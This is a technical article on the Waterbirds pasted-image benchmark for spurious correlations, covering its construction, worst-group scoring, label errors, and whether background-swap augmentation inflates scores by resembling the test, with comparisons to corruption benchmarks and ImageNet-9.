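# Pasted-image benchmarks for spurious correlations and the augmentations that resemble them

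## How the Waterbirds benchmark is built and scored

Waterbirds is a set of 11,788 pictures for testing whether an image classifier recognises a bird or the scenery behind it. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They made each picture by cutting a bird out of one photograph and pasting it onto a landscape from another. The classifier labels each picture as either waterbird or landbird. In the training pictures, nearly all waterbirds appear over water and nearly all landbirds over land, while in the test pictures each kind of bird appears equally often over both. A classifier that has learned to answer "waterbird" whenever it detects water therefore does well in training and badly on part of the test.

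Pictures pasted together in this way are called composites, and benchmarks made of them are commonly used to test methods meant to make classifiers ignore the background. Some of those methods also paste birds onto new backgrounds during training, so part of any higher score may come from training on pictures that resemble the test pictures.

### Terms

A spurious correlation is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it. *MaskTune* (Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022), a paper on a fine-tuning method, gives the example of cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green fields and most photographs of camels show desert, so a classifier can tell the animals apart by the ground they stand on, but it will then fail on a cow in a desert. The foreground of an image is the pixels of the labelled object, and the background is all the other pixels.

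A group is the set of all images that share a label and a background type. Waterbirds has two labels and two background types, so it has four groups. The minority groups are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, where the usual pairing of bird and background does not hold.

Empirical risk minimisation, or ERM, is ordinary training. It looks for the network parameters θ that make the average loss over the n training pictures as small as possible, where the loss ℓ is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse:

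$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Only 56 of the 4,795 pictures in the Waterbirds training set show waterbirds on land. A network can misclassify all 56 and still have a low average loss, so empirical risk minimization (ERM), which minimizes that average, does little to correct these errors.

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average over all pictures with the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

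$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta \max_{g} \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

where n_g is the number of training pictures in group g. In the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues, every group carries a weight. At each step the algorithm draws a picture, multiplies the weight of its group by a factor that grows with the loss, rescales the weights so that they sum to one, and then updates the network by an amount proportional to that group's weight. If the network keeps mistaking waterbirds on land for landbirds, weight moves to that group until those 56 pictures dominate the updates. The method needs group labels: someone has to record the background type of each training picture, although the network never receives that information as an input.

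Background-swap augmentation adds training images that show the same foreground on other backgrounds, without changing the objective. For example, an albatross over the sea can be cut out, pasted in front of a bamboo forest, and added to the training set with the label "waterbird" unchanged. This creates new pictures of waterbirds on land, whereas group DRO gives more weight to the existing 56.

### From bird photographs to composites

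The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. Each photograph has a species label and a mask marking which pixels belong to the bird. Sagawa and colleagues first grouped the species into two classes, waterbirds and landbirds. The waterbirds are the seabirds (albatross, auklet, cormorant, frigatebird, fulmar, gull, jaeger, kittiwake, pelican, puffin and tern) and the waterfowl (gadwall, grebe, mallard, merganser, guillemot and Pacific loon). All other species are landbirds.

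They then used the masks to crop each bird out of its photograph and placed it on a scene from Places, a large database of photographs sorted by type of location. The water backgrounds come from the ocean and natural lake categories, and the land backgrounds come from bamboo forest and broadleaf forest. All the land backgrounds are therefore forests, and the test set uses the same categories as the training set.

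The spurious correlation enters at the pairing step. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds go onto water and 5% onto land; 95% of landbirds go onto land and 5% onto water. For the division into training and test pictures, Sagawa and colleagues kept CUB's official split and set aside a random 20% of the training part for validation, that is, for choosing settings such as the learning rate and the moment to stop training. Rudner, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the GAP*, tabulated the resulting groups:

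| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| All | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |

(The running text of the same paper attaches the largest training share, 73%, to waterbirds on water. The table is right: that share belongs to landbirds on land.)

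In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water backgrounds, so the background no longer carries information about the label. Landbirds still outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one, as they do in CUB.

Sagawa and colleagues gave a statistical reason for balancing the backgrounds in the validation and test sets. With the 95/5 pairing, only about 64 of the 1,284 waterbirds in the test set would be on land, and the sampling error of an accuracy near 90% on that group would be about 3.7 percentage points. With the 642 in the balanced test set, it is about 1.2 points. The problem would be worse in the validation set, where only about 13 of the 266 waterbirds would be on land. A single picture would change that group's accuracy by seven to eight points, which is too coarse for choosing among training settings.

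Sagawa and colleagues also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which hair colour is the label and gender the spurious feature. Its rarest group, blond men, has 180 test pictures, and researchers cannot produce more on demand. In Waterbirds the experimenter chooses the background for each bird, so a rare group can be as large in the test set as the supply of birds allows. The code that Sagawa and colleagues released also lets other researchers choose different backgrounds or group sizes.

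The balanced validation set has a drawback, which Sagawa et al. acknowledged. In a typical application, a practitioner would split off part of the skewed training data for validation, which would make tuning for the worst group harder and noisier. Waterbirds scores come from models whose settings were chosen on data with the same mix of groups as the test set, an advantage few practitioners would have.

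### Two scores

Let A_g be the share of test pictures in group g that the classifier labels correctly. Worst-group accuracy is the smallest of the four values:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g} A_g$$

The plain average over the test pictures would describe a population in which half of all waterbirds live in forests, which is not the population the network trained on. Sagawa and colleagues therefore weight each group's test accuracy by that group's share of the training set:

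$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n} A_g = 0.730\,A_1 + 0.038\,A_2 + 0.012\,A_3 + 0.220\,A_4$$

with the groups in the order of the table above. This estimates the accuracy the classifier would reach on new pictures with the training set's 95/5 pairing.

Suppose a classifier ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" for every water background and "landbird" for every land background. It classifies all landbirds on land and all waterbirds on water correctly, and everything else incorrectly. Its weighted average accuracy is 95.0%, but its worst-group accuracy is 0%. The average hides errors on small groups because they have little weight. Waterbirds on land have a weight of 1.2%, so a classifier that gets 40% of them wrong loses less than half a percentage point.

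### The original results

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds to compare training objectives, specifically to test whether group DRO helps large networks that can fit their training data perfectly. They also ran the comparison on CelebA and on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs. For Waterbirds, they started from a ResNet-50, a standard image network, already trained on other images. They trained all models without data augmentation "for simplicity", so every Waterbirds model learned from the same 4,795 composites and no method could gain by adding pictures.

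They trained with both objectives under several regimes. The test accuracies below, in percent, are a historical baseline that later methods have exceeded.

| Training regime | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 300 passes over the data | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
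| Early stopping, one pass | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |

In the standard regime, ERM reached 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Group DRO did better there, but on CelebA both objectives reached 41.1% on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues attribute group DRO's weak results to the networks fitting the training set perfectly. Once a network classifies every training picture correctly, the loss is close to zero in all groups, so there is almost no worst-group loss left to reduce. The network's errors on rare groups then appear only on new pictures.

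The other two regimes stop the network short of a perfect fit, so it has to trade accuracy on some groups for accuracy on others. ERM loses accuracy on the rare pictures. After one pass over the data, its worst-group accuracy is 6.7% and its average is 93.8%, close to the hypothetical classifier that ignores the bird. Group DRO reaches a worst-group accuracy of 86.0% under the same early stopping. ERM's 60.0% comes from a different regime, so a comparison between it and Group DRO's 86.0% reflects differences in both regime and objective.

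In a fairer comparison in the same paper, penalty strength and stopping time were tuned separately for each objective, and the model with the best validation accuracy was kept. ERM reached 63.7% on the worst group and group DRO 91.4%. A third objective, which samples all four groups equally often, reached 88.0%. Most of the gain on Waterbirds thus came from showing the network the rare groups more often. The more elaborate weighting of group DRO added 3.4 points, about twice the sampling error of the difference. The ERM baseline also depends on such choices. Rudner and colleagues list it at 74.9% in their comparison, and any improvement measured against that figure is 15 points smaller than one measured against the original 60.0%.

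### Three mislabelled species

Some of the labels are wrong. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, name three land birds that the dataset labels as waterbirds: Western Wood-Pewee, Eastern Towhee and Western Meadowlark. They credit the finding to Taghanaki and colleagues, who attributed the errors to similar species names and published a corrected copy of the dataset. Terns are on the list of seabirds, and a careless text search for "tern" would also match "Eastern" and "Western", which may be how the errors happened.

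Jo and colleagues ran into the consequences of these errors while making a harder version of the benchmark. In their version, the training pictures of waterbirds on land show only waterfowl and the test pictures of that group show only seabirds, so a classifier has to cope with unfamiliar species as well as an unusual background. Group DRO scored 91.7% on the worst group in this version and 90.6% in the original, although it should have done worse on the harder one. This happened because Jo and colleagues had corrected the three species in the harder version but not in the original. When they corrected the original too, group DRO's score on it rose to 94.1%, which was higher than on the harder version, as expected.

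The counts make an effect of that size plausible. CUB has on average about 29 test photographs per species, so the three species make up roughly 87 of the 1,284 test waterbirds, or 7%. Under the original labels, a classifier that correctly identifies a meadowlark as a landbird is marked wrong. The correction also raised group DRO's score by 3.5 points, which is more than the differences the benchmark is supposed to measure. On the original labels, the five methods in Jo and colleagues' comparison that use group labels all score between 89.2% and 90.8%.

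The affected pictures are easy to find because the Hugging Face copy of Waterbirds lists each image's species along with its label and background. Anyone can look up the three species and change "waterbird" to "landbird". The correction has to cover all three splits, because the training pictures are mislabeled too and a network will learn the wrong labels.

Relabelling also moves pictures between groups. The construction put 95% of supposed waterbirds on water, so most training pictures of these three species have water backgrounds and become landbirds on water once relabelled. By the same average, this would add about 70 pictures to a minority group that had 184. The correlation in the training set weakens a little, the weights used to compute average accuracy change, and anyone who wants the exact 95/5 pairing back must paste those birds again. Scores on corrected labels are therefore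 not comparable with older ones unless somebody retrains the older methods, which Jo and colleagues did only for group DRO and their own method.

The error still appears in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026), which drew on Waterbirds for a test of models that process both images and text. The test used ordinary CUB photographs without pasted backgrounds, but its species table lists the towhee, the meadowlark and the wood-pewee under "water".

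## Why an augmentation can resemble the test it is scored on

Background-swap augmentation repeats most of the procedure Sagawa and colleagues used to make the Waterbirds test pictures. If it raises a network's worst-group accuracy, we can't tell from the score alone whether the network learned to ignore backgrounds in general or improved only because it trained on pictures like those in the test.

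### The test set as a product distribution

Let f be a foreground, b a background and y a label, and let paste(f, b) be the operation that lays the cut-out bird over the scene. Every Waterbirds picture, in training and test alike, has the form x = paste(f, b). The two sets differ in how the background relates to the label:

$$p_{\text{train}}(f,b,y) = p(y)\,p(f\mid y)\,p(b\mid y)$$

$$p_{\text{test}}(f,b,y) = p(y)\,p(f\mid y)\,q(b)$$

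In the training set, the background distribution p(b | y) is 95% water for waterbirds and 5% water for landbirds. In the test set, both labels have the same background distribution q, which is half water and half land. This is a product distribution, meaning the probability of a picture is the probability of its bird times the probability of its scene.

The best answer to a given picture therefore differs between the two sets. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a training picture shows a waterbird are

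$$\frac{p(\text{waterbird}\mid f,b)}{p(\text{landbird}\mid f,b)} = \frac{p(\text{waterbird}\mid f)}{p(\text{landbird}\mid f)} \times \frac{p(b\mid \text{waterbird})}{p(b\mid \text{landbird})}$$

For a water background the last factor is 0.95/0.05 = 19. Suppose the bird is hard to make out, and its shape makes "landbird" ten times as likely as "waterbird". Over water the odds become 19 to 10 in favour of "waterbird", so a network trained on this data does best to answer "waterbird". In the test set the last factor is q(b)/q(b) = 1, and the same answer is wrong ten times out of eleven.

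Background swapping takes a training bird and chooses a scene for it without regard to its label:

$$p_{\text{swap}}(f,b,y) = p(y)\,p(f\mid y)\,r(b)$$

Here r is the method's rule for choosing backgrounds. It cancels out of the odds just as q does, so as long as r includes both land and water, the best possible classifier for the swapped pictures is also the best possible classifier for the test pictures. If r equals q, the two sets of pictures follow the same distribution. The test is then in-distribution, with new birds and scenes drawn from the same sources in the same proportions as the training data. The benchmark was meant to measure how a classifier copes with a changed distribution, but in this case it measures ordinary generalisation.

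### What the training counts give

On Waterbirds, the group counts in the training set determine how close r comes to q. The simplest rule picks the new background uniformly at random from the 4,795 training pictures. Of these, 1,241 have a water background (1,057 waterbirds and 184 landbirds), so the rule puts water behind 25.9% of the birds in each class.

Another rule picks one of the two labels at random, then a training picture with that label, and uses its background. The share of water is then

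$$\frac12\cdot\frac{184}{3682} + \frac12\cdot\frac{1057}{1113} = 50.0\%$$

which is the test proportion. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, use this rule because it works without a record of each picture's background type. The match with the test set depends on the symmetry of the benchmark. Had Sagawa and colleagues put 95% of waterbirds on water but only 80% of landbirds on land, the same rule would have put water behind 57.5% of birds.

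If a method gives every training picture a new background, the four groups have these shares, in percent:

| Group | Original training set | Background from any picture | Background by random label | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73.0 | 56.9 | 38.4 | 38.9 |
| Landbird on water | 3.8 | 19.9 | 38.4 | 38.9 |
| Waterbird on land | 1.2 | 17.2 | 11.6 | 11.1 |
| Waterbird on water | 22.0 | 6.0 | 11.6 | 11.1 |

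The last two columns differ by half a percentage point because of how CUB divides its photographs into training and test sets. Drawing backgrounds from any picture still makes label and background independent, though it doesn't match the test proportions. It raises the number of waterbirds on land from 56 to about 825 in each pass over the data and makes waterbirds on water the smallest group. Worst-group accuracy doesn't depend on group sizes in the test set, so the mismatch in proportions probably matters less than the independence.

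Swapping also adds variety, since pairing the 1,113 training waterbirds with the 3,554 land scenes can produce nearly four million different pictures of a waterbird on land. But they all show the same 1,113 birds, and the test set contains other birds, so a network still has to learn what waterbirds look like.

### The shared steps

The augmentation and the test set are constructed similarly in more than their proportions. The table compares how images are made for the test set, in a typical background swap on Waterbirds, and in ordinary photography.

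| | Test set | Background swap | Ordinary photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks | CUB's bird outlines | The same outlines, or a network's estimate of them | None |
| Paste operation | Bird pixels overwrite scene pixels | The same | Light, shadow and water join bird and scene |
| Foreground source | CUB photographs | Other CUB photographs | Any camera at any distance |
| Background source | Four Places categories | The same four, with the old bird filled in | Anywhere |
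| Independence | Scene unrelated to label | The same | Species keep to their habitats |
| Separability | The bird's pixels alone settle the label | The same | The bird may be blurred or hidden, and the scene may help |

A method could avoid some of these overlaps by finding the birds with its own detector, or by taking scenes from another collection that includes streets and deserts. It would still make the scene independent of the label, as the test does, because breaking that link is its purpose.

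Separability determines whether swapping the background in a finished picture is legitimate. Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020) worked out the condition in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*. In their causal model, a hidden common cause, such as the country where someone took a photograph, influences both the landscape and the animal. The landscape produces some features of the image, h_d (such as colours and textures), and the animal produces others, h_y (such as its shape). A function f_X combines them into the picture, x = f_X(h_d, h_y).

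The cleanest way to break the correlation would be a physical intervention, written do(h_d), such as moving a cow to a desert and photographing it there. An augmentation can stand in for this if

$$\text{aug}(f_X(h_d,h_y)) = f_X(\text{do}(h_d),h_y)$$

Editing the finished picture has to give the same result as changing the landscape before the picture was made. Ilse and colleagues call this property intervention-augmentation equivariance. They add that practitioners usually cannot check it, since an edit may miss some of the landscape's features or damage some of the animal's.

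Background swapping assumes that pasting an animal onto a new scene gives the image that f_X would have produced for that animal in that scene. On Waterbirds this holds almost by definition, because f_X is itself a paste operation. Cutting a bird out of a composite and pasting it onto another scene gives the picture that Sagawa and colleagues would have made had they picked that scene, apart from any traces left where a method filled in the scene's previous bird. With a photograph, f_X includes the light, the lens and the water around the animal. If someone cuts out a swimming mallard and pastes it into a bamboo forest, the mask ends at the waterline and the result is the upper half of a duck among tree trunks, a picture no photographer could have taken. Waterbirds therefore tests background swapping where its central assumption is true, and a good score there doesn't show how much the method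 loses when the assumption is only roughly true.

### Composites in training, or only in the test

On Waterbirds, the overlap between swapping and the test goes beyond pasting artefacts such as hard edges and mismatched light. Swapping also makes the bird independent of the scene, in a setting where the two can be cleanly separated, and it uses scenes from the same categories as the test. Familiarity with the artefacts cannot explain why swapping beats the ERM baseline, because the baseline also trains on 4,795 composites that contain them.

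The situation changes when a classifier trains on ordinary photographs and only the test pictures are composites, as in ImageNet-9, a benchmark that pastes objects from ImageNet photographs onto other backgrounds. An ERM network then meets cut edges for the first time in the test. It may fail because the background misleads it, or because the edges and odd lighting disturb it whatever the background shows. As a rough approximation,

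$$A_{\text{random}} \approx A_{\text{photo}} - L_{\text{artefact}} - L_{\text{background}}$$

where A_random is accuracy on composites with random backgrounds, A_photo is accuracy on the original photographs, and the two L terms are the losses from each cause. A method that trains on its own composites can reduce either loss. If it reduces only the loss from artefacts, its score rises while its reliance on backgrounds stays where it was.

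Composites with same-class backgrounds help separate the two effects, because they contain artefacts but no misleading scene. Subtracting A_random from the accuracy on these composites gives the background gap, in which the artefact term roughly cancels. This assumes that the accuracy lost to artefacts and the accuracy lost to misleading backgrounds add up, which may be false if a network relies more on the background when the object's edges look strange.

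### Why resemblance can be harmless

A gain on Waterbirds can still be real when the augmentation resembles the test. Some resemblance is unavoidable, because any test for reliance on backgrounds and any remedy that works by changing the training pictures must both break the link between background and label.

There is also a principled reason to train on a product distribution, whatever the test looks like. Puli and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, call it the nuisance-randomized distribution. A nuisance is a feature, such as the background, whose relation to the label can change between datasets. They consider representations of the input given which the label and nuisance are independent. They prove that, among these, the representation most informative about the label under the nuisance-randomized distribution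 performs best however label and nuisance are related in the test data. On this view, a swapping method's training data resembles the Waterbirds test set because the method trains on the right distribution and Sagawa and colleagues chose the right distribution for the test.

*An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (2025) treats augmentation as a soft intervention, which alters the process generating the input without fixing the input to a set value. It proves that augmentation reduces the bias from a hidden common cause if and only if it perturbs the input along the spurious features. Knowing that an edit leaves the label unchanged is therefore not enough, and practitioners may need domain knowledge to choose the right edit. The description of the Waterbirds dataset names the background as the spurious feature, so a method that swaps backgrounds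 can assume what other methods have to infer from the data or from group labels.

The strongest evidence that pasting teaches something real comes from *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* by Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), a group that includes all four people who made Waterbirds. They worked with iWildCam, a collection of photographs from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that photograph passing animals. The classifier has to name the species, and it is tested on photographs from cameras that supplied no training pictures. Photographs from one camera share nearly the same background, so a network can come to associate a species with the trees in front of that camera.

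Gao and colleagues cut out the animals, pasted them onto other training backgrounds, and tested on unaltered photographs. They used macro F1, which measures how completely and precisely the classifier finds each species, then averages over species so that rare ones count as much as common ones. On unseen cameras, macro F1 was 30.2% without augmentation and 34.7% with pasting onto any training background, with standard errors of half a point or less. Since the test photographs contained nothing pasted, the 4.5-point gain cannot come from artifacts, such as cut edges, shared by the augmentation and the test.

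In the same experiment, Gao and colleagues raised the score further, to 36.5%, by pasting each animal only onto backgrounds from cameras that had photographed its species. This was 1.8 points higher than pasting onto any background, which treats animal and background as independent and so discards the evidence that habitat gives about species. A wild elephant is very unlikely to turn up in a Guatemalan forest, and in a blurred picture the surroundings may be the best clue available. Discarding this evidence does not lower the score on Waterbirds, because the test backgrounds there carry no information about the label.

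Gao and colleagues analysed the trade-off in a linear model where the label depends partly on the animal and partly on habitat. Let D be the number of training cameras, p_dom the number of features that vary between cameras, and K a constant that grows with the importance of habitat. Without augmentation, the expected excess error on new cameras is at least K(1 − D/p_dom) when D is smaller than p_dom. If an augmentation randomises every background feature, including habitat, the excess error is exactly K, however many cameras there are. In this model, indiscriminate pasting can therefore do worse than no augmentation, though on iWildCam it did better. The analysis assumes unlimited pictures per camera, which may explain the difference. In their simulations, randomising everything also beat no augmentation when there were few pictures and few cameras, but did worse once there were many cameras.

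### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

A network should do well on Waterbirds whether it has learned to ignore backgrounds or has trained on near-copies of the test images. The two cases should give different results on tests that don't share the steps in the table of overlaps. If the network ignores backgrounds, its gain over ERM should persist with different masks, a different way of blending the edges, scenes from outside the four Places categories and, above all, ordinary photographs of waterbirds away from water. If the gain comes from resemblance to the test, it should shrink as each shared step is removed.

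A new test may be harder than the old one, which would lower every score, so its builders should match the two in difficulty for a plain ERM network and compare gains over that baseline. Where the training data are photographs, they should also train a control network on composites whose backgrounds come from pictures of the same class. These composites expose the network to pasting artefacts but leave the correlation intact, so the control's gain over ERM is the part of the augmentation's gain due to artefacts.

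### A measured precedent from image corruptions

Researchers have run a similar experiment on corruption benchmarks. ImageNet-C applies 15 synthetic corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, to ImageNet photographs at five strengths each, and CIFAR-10-C does the same to CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. To keep the test fair, researchers leave these corruptions out of their training augmentations. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that this precaution is not enough. In a small experiment, they trained networks on overlaid, slightly shifted copies of each image. No training image contained motion blur, but the networks did much better on it than a baseline trained on clean images, because overlaid shifted copies look blurred. Colour augmentations gave no gain.

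To measure the resemblance, they took a network trained with default augmentation only and read off the activations of its last hidden layer, f̂(x), for an image x. They represented a transform t by the average change it makes to those activations:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big]$$

The minimal sample distance between an augmentation scheme p_a and a corruption p_c is then

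$$d_{\text{MSD}}(p_a,p_c) = \min_{a \in \mathbb{A} \sim p_a} \big\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_c}[f(c)] \big\rVert$$

where 𝔸 is a finite sample of transforms from the scheme. It is the distance from the average corruption to the single closest augmentation in the sample.

Mintun and colleagues compared the minimal sample distance with the distance between the averages of the two distributions, using training data that mixed two corruptions, impulse noise (scattered bright pixels) and motion blur. As they reduced the share of impulse noise, the distance between the averages grew steadily. The error on impulse noise and the minimal sample distance both stayed low until the share was almost zero, since a few similar examples were enough to keep them low.

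They then combined nine basic transforms, five geometric and four of colour, in every possible way to get 512 augmentation schemes. They trained a network with each scheme and compared its error on every CIFAR-10-C corruption with the distance, which they computed from 100,000 sampled augmentations. The rank correlation exceeded 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, where 1 would mean that the schemes have the same order by distance and by error. It reached 0.90 for impulse noise. The exceptions were pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27).

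If resemblance explains part of the success of published augmentations, they should do worse on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and built a second benchmark, ImageNet-C̄, from the ten that were farthest from ImageNet-C. They set the strengths so that a network with default augmentation made about as many errors on the new benchmark as on the old one, and they fixed this procedure before looking at how any other augmentation performed. The table gives error rates in percent and the gains over default augmentation calculated from them.

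| Augmentation | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, ImageNet-C̄ | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default only | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise in square patches, and AugMix, which chains and blends many common transforms, perform equally well on ImageNet-C. On the dissimilar corruptions, Patch Gaussian keeps about an eighth of its gain and AugMix keeps three fifths. The last row is less directly comparable because it comes from a pre-trained model with different training settings. Five models that owe their robustness mainly to architecture or extra data showed no consistent loss, with errors changing by between −3.4 and +1.1 points, so the dissimilar corruptions are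 not harder for every model.

The size of the loss depends on which corruptions are used. Without two of the ten, a type of noise and a checkerboard pattern, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have scored 57.3% and 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for default augmentation, so their gains would have almost disappeared.

A scheme also needs only a little resemblance to the test to benefit from it. When Mintun and colleagues restricted AugMix on CIFAR-10 to the roughly 100 transforms closest to the test corruptions, it did only slightly better than the full scheme. Restricting it to the least similar transforms raised the error by around five points. By analogy, a method that swaps the background in only a small share of its training pictures could still get most of the benefit on a pasted-image test.

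Corruptions change only an image's appearance, whereas a background swap changes its content, so these figures do not predict how much of a Waterbirds gain would carry over to other images. The figures do show that a benchmark can substantially overstate a gain even when researchers keep the exact test transforms out of training.

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) compared results on ImageNet-C with results on real blurry photographs and concluded that gains on the synthetic corruptions track gains on real ones. They pointed out that the transforms in AugMix and DeepAugment do not overlap with ImageNet-C's corruptions, a safeguard that the motion-blur experiment later undermined. Taori and colleagues (2020) reached a conflicting conclusion about real images. Mintun and colleagues suggest that both could be right if gains carry over only to real corruptions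 that look like the synthetic ones, but they did not test this on real corruptions.

*A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (December 2021) describes the same pattern, in which training on some corruptions preserves accuracy on those corruptions but degrades it on unseen ones. The review summarizes published work and adds no independent replication, but it suggests that the finding was not specific to one laboratory's choice of transforms.

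Mintun and colleagues also proposed that, if augmentations act as a training set and corruptions as a test set, researchers need a separate validation set of dissimilar transforms for choosing their settings, and that the extra corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C are too close to its test corruptions for this purpose. Waterbirds has the same weakness in a stronger form, because its validation pictures come from the same masks, paste operation and four scene categories as its test pictures. A researcher who tunes the size of the pasted birds or the softness of their edges on that validation set is fitting the augmentation to the procedure that made the test.

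## Experiments that separate background reliance from pasting artefacts

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built ImageNet-9 to measure the harm from misleading backgrounds separately from the harm from pasting artefacts. The benchmark merges 370 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a collection of photographs, into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each broad class has 5,045 training pictures and 450 test pictures.

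### The versions of ImageNet-9

ImageNet has rectangles around some of its objects but no outlines, so Xiao and colleagues cut out the objects with GrabCut, an algorithm that starts from a rectangle and sorts the pixels into object and background, mainly by colour. To make a background without an object, they deleted everything inside the rectangle in another photograph and filled the hole with copies of the largest strip of scenery outside it. They avoided filling it with a neural network because the network may have learned that a hole in a picture of a flower usually contains an insect.

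With these parts they made seven altered versions of the original pictures:

| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Mixed-Same | Cut out and pasted | From a random picture of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Cut out and pasted | From a random picture of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | Cut out and pasted | From a random picture of the next class in a fixed order |
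| Only-FG | Cut out and pasted | Black |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | Rectangle filled with strips of scenery | Unchanged |

Xiao and colleagues manually removed test-set cut-outs that missed the object or kept much of its old background. They did not do this for the training set, so the training composites probably contain more bad cut-outs.

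### The background gap

In ImageNet-9, the background gap is a network's accuracy on Mixed-Same minus its accuracy on Mixed-Rand. The two sets are made with the same pasting steps and differ only in whether the new background matches the object's class.

A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet classifies 96.2% of the original pictures correctly, 82.3% of the Mixed-Same pictures and 76.3% of the Mixed-Rand pictures. Its background gap is 82.3 − 76.3 = 6.0 points. Accuracy drops by 19.9 points from the originals to Mixed-Rand, but attributing all of that to the background would ignore the 13.9 points already lost on Mixed-Same, where the background still belongs to the right class.

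Xiao and colleagues also trained networks on IN-9L, which contains every ImageNet picture from the 370 classes (about four times as many pictures as ImageNet-9), labelled only with the nine broad classes. The accuracies below are in percent and the differences in percentage points.

| ResNet-50 trained on | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Original minus Mixed-Same | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
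| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 96.2 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 13.9 | 6.0 |
| IN-9L, nine classes | 96.3 | 89.9 | 75.6 | 6.4 | 14.3 |

The two networks are almost equally accurate on the originals and on Mixed-Rand, so they would score about the same on a benchmark with only those two test sets. But changing the background's class lowers the IN-9L network's accuracy more than twice as much as the other network's. Xiao and colleagues considered ImageNet's finer classes and larger size as possible reasons but did not settle the question. In a separate experiment, training on 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones reduced the gap by 2.3 points, while adding more pictures of the same classes hardly changed it.

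The 13.9 points are an upper estimate of how much artefacts lower the ImageNet network's accuracy, because pasting also takes the object out of its own scene. A Mixed-Same background comes from the same broad class but not necessarily from the same kind of place, so an albatross may end up in front of a garden hedge.

The gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand accuracy probably underestimates background reliance. Mixed-Rand draws each background from a random class, which is the object's own class one time in nine, so some of its backgrounds are helpful. Cut-outs can also keep slivers of their old background, which indicate the right class. In Mixed-Same these slivers repeat what the new background already indicates, but in Mixed-Rand they may be the only helpful background in the image, so they can raise accuracy there and narrow the gap.

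### Training on composites

Xiao and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on each version and tested every network on every version. In the table, rows are training sets, columns are test sets, and entries are accuracies in percent. Random guessing would give 11.1%.

| Trained on | Original | IN-9L | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Mixed-Next | Only-FG | No-FG | Only-BG-T | Only-BG-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
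| Original | 86.0 | 80.4 | 73.8 | 53.6 | 48.8 | 63.2 | 42.2 | 40.5 | 32.9 |
| IN-9L | 96.3 | 94.6 | 89.9 | 75.6 | 71.2 | 84.1 | 55.8 | 43.6 | 34.0 |
| Mixed-Same | 75.0 | 69.2 | 74.4 | 51.4 | 45.4 | 61.7 | 39.9 | 41.6 | 35.2 |
| Mixed-Rand | 73.2 | 67.5 | 71.3 | 71.5 | 71.1 | 74.9 | 26.7 | 14.6 | 15.3 |
| Mixed-Next | 52.3 | 46.4 | 48.5 | 53.3 | 78.1 | 59.6 | 16.2 | 8.2 | 11.2 |
| Only-FG | 54.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 | 35.9 | 33.0 | 84.2 | 27.9 | 22.6 | 23.6 |
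| No-FG | 48.9 | 47.6 | 42.8 | 18.7 | 13.7 | 31.5 | 70.9 | 42.5 | 36.8 |
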